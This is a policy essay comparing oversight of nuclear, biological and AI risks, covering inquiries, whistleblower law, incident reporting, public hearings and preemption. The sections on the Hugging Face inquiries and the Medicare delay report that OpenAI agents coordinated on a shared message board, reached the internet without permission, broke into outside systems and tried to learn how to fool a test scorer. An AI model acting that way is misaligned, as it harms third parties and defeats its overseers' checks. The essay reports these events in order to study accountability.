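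### Commissions with subpoenas

An incident report gives the company's version of events. To check it, investigators may need documents and answers that the company and its staff would rather not give.

President Carter appointed a commission two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and its twelve members included a woman who lived near the plant. Congress gave it the power to subpoena documents and take testimony under oath. The commission collected more than 150 sworn statements and reported within seven months of the accident.

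The Kemeny Commission found that operators at Three Mile Island had turned a minor fault into a serious accident by cutting back the emergency cooling. Operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake in September 1977, after a valve stuck open there too, but their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged his company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had sent none by the time of the accident. The commission could reconstruct this failure because it could obtain the company's internal memos and question the people who wrote and received them.

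Carter rejected the commission's advice to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator but gave the agency's chairman more power. The NRC improved operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009. Democratic leaders in Congress chose six of its members and Republican leaders chose four. The commission could issue subpoenas only if its Democratic chairman and Republican vice-chairman agreed, or if a majority that included at least one Republican appointee voted to do so. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses. When Goldman Sachs sent it electronic files equivalent to about 2.5 billion pages, the commission accused the bank of trying to overwhelm it with documents and issued a subpoena.

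The financial crisis commission reported in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, but all four Republican appointees dissented. Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act six months earlier, so the findings came too late to shape the main reform. The commission also referred possible crimes to the Justice Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren reported in 2016 that none of the nine people named in those referrals had been prosecuted. The commission's lasting benefit was the evidence it published, including the confidential report on examiners' deference at the New York Fed. The Kemeny Commission had a narrower subject and less partisan membership, and reported while the government was still deciding how to respond.

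### The Hugging Face inquiries

OpenAI investigated itself after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers were involved and that the company's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp what this meant. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it.

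According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company's technical report says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. The report also says that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents in training for exploiting their surroundings.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a separate report on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents could already generate the answers to a cybersecurity test, and mainly wanted to find out how its automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected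 early press accounts, which said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The investigators could make this correction because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

However, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, and all seven questions concerned the agents. The investigators were therefore not asked to find out why employees let the evaluation continue after the June alert. They also did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how it rewarded bad behaviour.

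The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR had asked for a month earlier, which would let investigators interview staff, read complete transcripts, search the training data and run the models involved. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they had no direct access to the company's systems. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. The company could remove any non-public information from their report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

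METR acknowledges that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. A body with subpoena power would not have this worry, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive wants a law requiring companies to publish the instructions and the agents' actions. Some of that material would help attackers, so a better law would give all of it to investigators and let them decide what to withhold from the public.

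State officials can demand evidence. Fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the company published its findings, according to CyberScoop. California's later lawsuit also lets the state seek documents and sworn testimony. But prosecutors look for violations of the law, whereas the Kemeny Commission could ask what had gone wrong even where nobody had broken a rule. Prosecutors may also settle before the public sees the evidence.

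### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Investigators may never ask the right question unless an employee suggests it. Since 1978 federal law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems, including the employees of contractors. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. If she shows that her report contributed to the decision to punish her, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

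The NRC can separately punish a company for retaliating. George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained for years that the plant was putting too much hot fuel into its storage pool at once. *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. That October the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an independent body to monitor how the company handled employees' concerns, and in 1997 it fined the company $2.1 million for a range of violations. By then Galatis had decided that his career in the industry was over, and although a legal remedy can replace a whistleblower's lost wages, it can't make other employers want to hire them.

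The SEC pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under a programme Congress created in 2010, a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. By September 2024 the commission had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person. Awards can compensate people for a ruined career, but only when the company has broken securities law. An engineer who reports a dangerous AI model would get nothing unless the company had also, for example, misled its investors about it.

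Some employment contracts discourage people from reporting. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such disclosures. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make them, and it had already dropped a term that stopped former employees from criticising it.

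### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If lives are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

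California's definition is narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York rewrote its act in March 2026 to follow California's closely.

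SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but this covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Other employees must rely on a general California law that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law covers former employees and many contractors, and it protects reports of serious public dangers even if nobody has broken the law. However, employees usually have to try to raise the problem with their employer before they go to the government.

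| | First report due | What the public sees | Staff with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | One to eight hours | Reports naming the plant, usually within days | All employees, including contractors' |
| Laboratories with listed microbes | Immediately | Annual totals without names | Mainly those working on federal grants or contracts |
| Publicly traded companies | Four business days after finding a cyberattack material | The company's filing | People who report securities violations, with possible awards |
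| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | An anonymised annual summary | Staff who manage catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | An annual report by a state office | Most workers, under general labour law |

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and the bill would protect whistleblowers. It would also override some state reporting laws. Requiring evaluators to report would be an improvement, because officials would no longer depend entirely on a company to report its own problems.

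### The Medicare delay

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved data that was not public and read parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered the break-in while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later.

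If the reporting period started on 12 August, OpenAI would have missed New York's 15 August deadline by 26 days and California's 27 August deadline by 14 days. But New York's law was not yet in force, and the incident probably didn't meet either law's definition of a reportable incident. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI.

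Even a timely report would have gone to state officials in California or New York, since neither state's law requires a developer to tell the victim. European law might not have helped either. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but as The Next Web points out, this duty applies to models they have put on the market. The agent in the Medicare case was internal.

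The longest delay came before any of these deadlines would have started to run. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives a company more time if it monitors its models badly. A stronger law would also require developers to keep records of what their agents do on outside systems and to review those records within a fixed period.

Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Australians learned of the incident later that month. Many of these details came out only in November, when a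 senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of messages.

At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting. For decades, reactor operators have had to report events they don't yet understand. An AI law could likewise require a developer to send a short first notice to the victim and a regulator's duty officer as soon as it knows that its model has broken into someone else's system, and a fuller account once it has investigated.

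### Telling investors about AI risks

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to require listed companies to report material AI incidents within four business days, as it does for cyberattacks, and to describe each year how they manage their AI risks. These companies already have lawyers and filing systems for such disclosures, and investors can sue over false ones. Strauss and colleagues found that companies rarely volunteer bad news. They examined 7,856 filings about AI that companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to announce significant events, and almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results.

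When Strauss and colleagues published their proposal in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and exempt from most of these duties. The duties begin when a company offers its shares to the public, as Anthropic prepared to do in 2026. But that May the SEC proposed letting every newly public company, whatever its size, follow lighter rules for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking And Interpretation Updates*. These companies could leave some risks out of their regular reports and would not need an auditor to vouch for their internal controls. If the SEC adopts this plan without an exception, some of the most powerful AI companies could have lighter duties than much older and less dangerous companies.

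A stock exchange can also set conditions for the companies it lists. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 1 December 2026). Tim O'Reilly, who worked on the disclosure proposal with Strauss, is an investor in the exchange. Few companies list there, so the standards would matter more if larger exchanges copied them. An exchange that adopted them alone might lose listings to a less demanding competitor.

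Securities law also defines importance by what matters to investors. A disaster that did $1 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe under California's law, but the damage would equal only 0.05 per cent of the value of a $2 trillion company. Investors might still care if the disaster led to lawsuits or a ban, but an intrusion like the one at Medicare might never affect the share price. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As the opinion article in Common Dreams points out, investors who read that warning can decide not to buy shares, but nobody has asked the rest of the public whether to accept the risk.

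## Public hearings, local consent and state law

Investors can read a company's warnings before they take on its risks. People who live near a planned laboratory or reactor sometimes get a public hearing instead, where they can question its developers, and a few communities have been able to refuse the project.

### Cambridge questions Harvard

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, to be run at P3, the second highest of four containment levels. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought this too risky for a crowded city. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a hearing for 23 June, the day the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced its safety guidelines. Vellucci had long been hostile to Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing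 ‘God’s Law’*.

In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan rejected suggestions to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, or to appoint a panel of scientists. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he wrote that he expected partisans to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Scientists were already divided over the hazards, so he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He chose nine residents, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor and a businessman who had been mayor. *Dealing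 With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the city's health commissioner, the first chairman, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The board met twice a week for about four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, eminent biologists, laboratory technicians and campaigners, and deliberated for another 25 hours. Cambridge Day (2026) compares its procedure to a jury's.

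The members all agreed that the research could go ahead with precautions beyond those NIH required. P3 experiments would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria. Laboratories would have to train all their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any that had infected a worker. A city committee would oversee the universities' safety committees, each of which would need a community member. The board also asked the federal government to extend its rules to industry.

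On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposed ban and adopted almost all of the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. A laboratory that broke the rules could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close it.

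The ordinance was less clear about factories. In 1980 the Swiss-based company Biogen announced plans for a plant in Cambridge. Vellucci claimed that firms without federal funding could tell the city "to go to hell", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980). He was wrong about experiments, but the council had not written the ordinance with large-scale manufacturing in mind. The council extended the rules in 1981, requiring annual inspections of large facilities and making companies share the cost of enforcement staff, The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports.

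Local rules clearly did not drive the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge. Biogen opened there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the rules helped to attract them, though being close to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) probably mattered at least as much. In neighbouring Somerville, however, Genetics Institute withdrew its application while the city was considering a similar ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation*.

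The board had the narrow task of considering accidents at P3 laboratories. The geneticist George Church, who worked at Harvard at the time, later complained that the debate had ignored bioterrorism. Park and Thacher wanted the board to go further but admired its independence, which they attributed partly to dissenting scientists and technicians who were willing to explain the case against Harvard. A city board that reviewed an AI developer's plans would need similar witnesses, but many of the people who know frontier models best have signed confidentiality agreements.

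### Fourteen years in Boston

In September 2003 a branch of NIH chose Boston's South End for a laboratory that would study germs as dangerous as Ebola. Boston University would run it. Residents sued in state and federal courts. In the federal suit, they argued that officials had not considered other sites and that minority residents already bore too many environmental hazards, according to The Scientist's *NIH sued by Boston biolab foes*.

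In 2006 a state judge, Ralph Gants, called Massachusetts's approval of the project "arbitrary and capricious". He found that the environmental review had not adequately considered other locations or the worst possible accident (*Court Orders Review for BU's Bio Lab*, 2006). During the appeal, the state's chief justice, Margaret Marshall, described the residents' campaign as a not-in-my-backyard squabble, according to *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents* (Smith, 2007). Three months later her court nonetheless ruled unanimously for the residents.

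The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, had just criticised a separate draft review by NIH. According to The Boston Phoenix, that draft concluded that the laboratory would be as safe in the South End as at two sites outside the city.

The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007) noted that the court's ruling did not stop construction of the building, which was already 70 per cent finished. The $200 million laboratory was completed in 2008 but stood mostly empty for years. A federal judge eventually found the risks "extremely low or beyond reasonably foreseeable", according to Higher Ed Dive. The city's health commission gave the final approval for the most dangerous research in December 2017, as The Boston Globe's *BU Lab will Begin Studying Deadly Viruses* (2017) reported.

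Both cities eventually allowed the research, but Cambridge took about eight months and Boston took longer. Cambridge's board started work before Harvard's laboratory was running, so it could set the conditions. In Boston, officials picked the site first, so opponents had to look for legal faults in that decision. They won a more careful study of the risks, but the site did not change. Some of the extra time in Boston was reasonable because its laboratory would handle far deadlier germs than Harvard's.

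### Getting into a reactor hearing

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone "whose interest may be affected" can ask for a hearing on a reactor licence. For a new reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission presumes that people who live within 50 miles have standing, or the right to take part.

A resident who has standing must also submit a "contention", a specific objection to the application. Under rules that the commission tightened in 1989, she has to identify the part she disputes, support her objection with facts or expert opinion, and show that it could affect the decision. She usually has 60 days to do this, although the application may run to thousands of pages. A panel of three judges, typically one lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to accept and then hears them. It would reject a general claim that nuclear power is unsafe, but might accept an engineer's evidence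 that the company's evacuation estimate had left out a hospital.

Experts are expensive, and Congress has long barred the commission from paying opponents' costs. California's utility regulator, by contrast, makes electricity companies pay the costs of outsiders who contribute substantially to its decisions.

An AI hearing would need a public document for people to challenge. A reactor company has to file a detailed application, and anyone can read most of it. AI developers publish safety frameworks and test results, but they mostly decide what to include, so a resident who suspected that a test had missed something would often have no published passage to cite.

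### Delay or discovery

Opponents have very rarely stopped a reactor through a hearing. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois after the local League of Women Voters challenged the quality of the contractors' work. It was the first time a board had refused one outright. The plant's owner reinspected the work, and the board approved the licence that autumn. In 2012 a board blocked a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French company owned the whole project, which US law then prohibited. The anti-nuclear group NIRS was among those who had raised the objection.

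But some hearings changed the rules, which a count of refusals doesn't show. In 1972 and 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission held long hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, cross-examined the government's own experts, several of whom turned out to doubt the commission's assumptions. The commission then adopted stricter rules. For example, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

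Supporters of nuclear power complain that hearings mainly added delay, and at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire they have a good case. Its builders finished the reactor in 1986, but the owners did not get a full licence until 1990, after a long fight over evacuation plans. The main owner went bankrupt in the meantime. At many other plants, boards heard objections during construction, so a hearing delayed the opening only if it outlasted the building work.

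The cooling hearings succeeded because outsiders could question experts directly. In 2004 the commission restricted cross-examination in most hearings, which saved time but removed the method that had worked best. In a 2025 order on reactor licensing, President Trump told the commission to streamline hearings further. An AI agency could limit delay with a firm deadline and still let opponents question a developer's evaluators.

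### Shoreham

In the 1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company announced plans for a reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. It expected the reactor to cost less than $100 million, but the final cost was more than $5 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island, federal rules required an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles of a reactor. Long Island is narrow, and many people fleeing Shoreham would have had to drive west on crowded roads towards New York City.

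In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely. The county refused to take part in planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company proposed to have its employees direct traffic, but a state court ruled that the company had no authority to do police work. The company finished the plant and tested it at low power.

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules so that it could approve a company's own emergency plan and assume that local officials would help in a real emergency. It gave the Shoreham plant a full licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar and never run it commercially, and in return the state let the company raise electricity prices. Customers on Long Island spent decades paying most of the plant's cost.

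Massachusetts also refused to plan for an evacuation around Seabrook, just across its border, yet that plant opened, which suggests that refusing to plan was not enough to stop a reactor. New York also set the prices that Shoreham's owner could charge, so the company needed the state's help to survive financially. The people of Suffolk County got the result they wanted, but only after the company had paid for construction, so an earlier vote would have been far cheaper.

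### Safety for Washington, costs for the states

New York could use electricity prices against Shoreham because federal law leaves them to the states. The Supreme Court had explained this division of authority in 1983, in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. California had passed a law in 1976 that blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two electricity companies argued that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted, or displaced, the California law.

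The court agreed that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so a state could not ban them because it thought them unsafe. But states could decide whether they needed a power station and whether it was worth the money. California argued that reactors might have to shut down if they ran out of space for their waste, leaving customers to pay. The justices accepted this economic reason and declined to investigate whether legislators had really been worried about safety.

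The following year the court held, by five votes to four, that a victim of plutonium contamination could seek punitive damages under state law. State juries could therefore punish a careless company even where the federal government had exclusive control of safety rules.

In March 2026 the White House proposed a similar division for AI. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), but they could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children. Local authorities would still decide where data centres go.

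When the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate reactor safety, a federal agency was already licensing and inspecting every reactor. By contrast, *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws* (Reyner, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress not to create a new regulator for AI. Under this plan, states would lose their power over how companies develop models, and no federal agency would have to license the models instead.

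### The order against state AI laws

President Trump had already tried to restrain the states on his own authority. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore invalid.

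None of this repealed a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president cannot create a statute by signing an order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument at each step. The order may still have influenced legislators. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Industry had already put the original law under heavy pressure, so it is hard to know how much the federal suit mattered.

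The case for one national standard is partly practical. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, says that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while others limit the personal information they can collect to do it. He expects small companies to suffer most, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), more than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of complying with the laws.

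There is also a democratic argument for a national standard. Developers usually train one model for the whole country, so a California rule can determine what Texans can use, although they never voted for it. The Supreme Court has tolerated this kind of influence. In 2023 it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

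But Texans can ask Congress to override California's AI laws, and Congress has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Illinois passed its audit law, and California and New York passed their incident-reporting laws, without waiting for Congress. These laws also conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests, since New York's closely follows California's.

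Preemption is easier to defend when Congress replaces the state laws with duties of its own, as a bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have done. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required independent audits of large developers every six months and barred states for three years from regulating how AI is built. States could still have regulated its use. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If each leading model stayed in the lead for 49 days, the recent median, about 22 models would lead over those three years. Several later federal proposals would let stronger state laws survive.

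### What a data centre vote can decide

A reactor most threatens the people near it, so it is reasonable to hear from those who live within 50 miles. An AI model has no equivalent area, because a company in California might train it in Tennessee, run copies in ten states and sell it in a hundred countries. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the people with the most reason to complain were Australians, who cannot vote in American elections.

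State and federal governments can still each oversee part of the problem. California can question the managers who work there, and any state can regulate how its hospitals use a model. A federal agency could hold hearings on the most dangerous models and grant standing based on exposure to harm instead of distance. Operators of hospitals and power grids could take part because attackers might use a model against them, and consumer or patient groups could speak for individuals who cannot afford an expert.

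Communities that host data centres usually have a more limited choice. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large proposed data centre, partly because of the water it would use. The developer kept the site outside the city and planned a cooling system that needed much less water. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents challenged an air-pollution permit for gas turbines at xAI's data centre. County officials approved 15 turbines in July 2025. They could decide how much pollution the turbines emitted, but not how xAI tested the models it trained there.

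Such decisions affect residents' air and electricity bills, and if enough towns refused, they could also slow the growth of computing power. But a developer turned away by one town can look for another. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports a similar concern from 1977, when a Cambridge councillor warned that scientists would do their experiments "in their basements in Belmont". A council that rejected a data centre out of fear of the AI models might also lose in court, since zoning law concerns the use of land. It would be safer to give reasons about water, noise or cost, as California did with reactors.

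In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined the two subjects, so the result does not show whether people were voting about electricity bills or dangerous models.

### Asking a random sample

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls avoid the problem of location by choosing participants at random from a whole population. They receive balanced information, question experts and discuss the choices in small groups. An assembly usually writes recommendations, while a deliberative poll surveys participants before and after the discussion to see how their views change.

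In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A control group answered the questions without deliberating, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the discussion from other changes in opinion. The design is strong for measuring informed opinion, but Meta chose the subject and did not have to act on the results.

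Belgium chose 60 people by lot for a panel on AI that met over three weekends in early 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel could advise on future policy, but it came too late to shape the EU's AI Act because negotiators had agreed on the main terms in December 2023.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, without the long discussions of an assembly. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial Claude 3 models. The public therefore had a small but traceable effect on a product, though Anthropic decided how large that effect would be.

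The Cambridge board was smaller than any of these groups, and a city official picked its members. It had more influence because the council had stopped the experiments and was waiting for its advice. A legislature could give a national AI panel a similar role by asking its advice on a pending decision, such as whether companies may let models do most of the work of building their successors. The panel would need access to evidence from inside the companies and to experts who disagree. The legislature would also have to hold a public vote on the panel's recommendations by a fixed date.

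## Who holds the regulator to account

A legislature that adopts advice from a citizens' panel still needs an agency to carry it out, and citizens need a way to correct that agency when it goes wrong. American voters elect the president, who nominates the agency's leaders, and Congress, which sets the agency's powers and budget. The Senate can reject the nominees, and courts decide whether the agency has acted within the law.

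The regulator's accountability to voters can fail in two ways. An industry can capture the regulator by supplying the expertise it lacks, hiring its staff and lobbying the politicians above it. A president can misuse the agency by ordering it to pursue critics or spare friends. Protecting regulators from the president makes misuse harder, but it also leaves fewer people able to correct a regulator that industry has captured.

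### Promoting and policing the atom

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its reactors. In the 1960s the division that developed reactors controlled the money for safety research, so the licensing staff had to ask that division for the tests they needed. In 1957 the commission had published an estimate that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update estimated as many as 45,000 deaths, but the commission withheld it. Outsiders obtained the papers in 1973.

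When Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, it also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", even about secrets. Unlike other joint committees, it could write bills and send them to both chambers. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom*, thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

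In 1956 the joint committee used that power well. The commission's safety advisers had warned that nobody knew enough to show that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld the warning and granted a construction permit. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, protested publicly, and the following year the committee used the Price-Anderson Act to make the advisers' reports public.

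Committee members wanted more candour from the commission, but they also wanted more reactors and often complained that it was building them too slowly. Several came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington. When public criticism of nuclear power grew around 1970, the committee mostly defended the programme. Other members of Congress had neither the secret information nor the staff to challenge the committee.

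In 1974 Congress broke up the commission, giving its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its development work to a separate energy agency. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several others. Both changes helped, but much of the old regulatory staff moved to the NRC, and after Three Mile Island the Kemeny Commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Abolishing the joint committee had a clearer effect, because sceptics in Congress could now challenge nuclear spending. In 1983 they cut off money for an experimental reactor in Tennessee that the committee had championed. Abolishing it also meant that no single committee knew the subject as well.

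### Collusion in Japan

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Until 2012 its main nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Senior officials often took jobs in the electricity industry when they retired.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament created an independent commission of inquiry, the first in its history. The commission's ten members had the power to demand documents. They interviewed more than 1,100 people and broadcast almost all their meetings. In July 2012 they reported that the disaster was man-made and had resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner. Both the company and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could leave the plant without electricity, but the agency did not make the company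 act.

In his preface to the English version, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed habits of Japanese culture, such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that this excused the individuals who had made the decisions. The American inquiry into Three Mile Island supports his objection, because it described similar complacency in a very different culture.

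The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which began work in September 2012, has five commissioners. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of parliament and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The law also restricts staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority streams its meetings online. In 2013 the lower house set up a committee to monitor it, as the inquiry had recommended.

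In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. In 2022 a campaign group had revealed that the authority's officials were meeting the economy ministry privately about letting reactors run for longer. The commissioners approved new rules for ageing reactors in February 2023 by four votes to one, and the dissenter objected that no new safety finding justified them. The public learned about both the private meetings and the dissent. So the reform made the regulator more willing to refuse a company, but it did not end private dealings with the ministry.

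### What makes an agency independent

Until 2026 American law protected the NRC's commissioners in much the same way. The five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president could dismiss one of them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This rule, known as removal protection, allowed a commissioner to vote against the president's wishes and still serve out her term.

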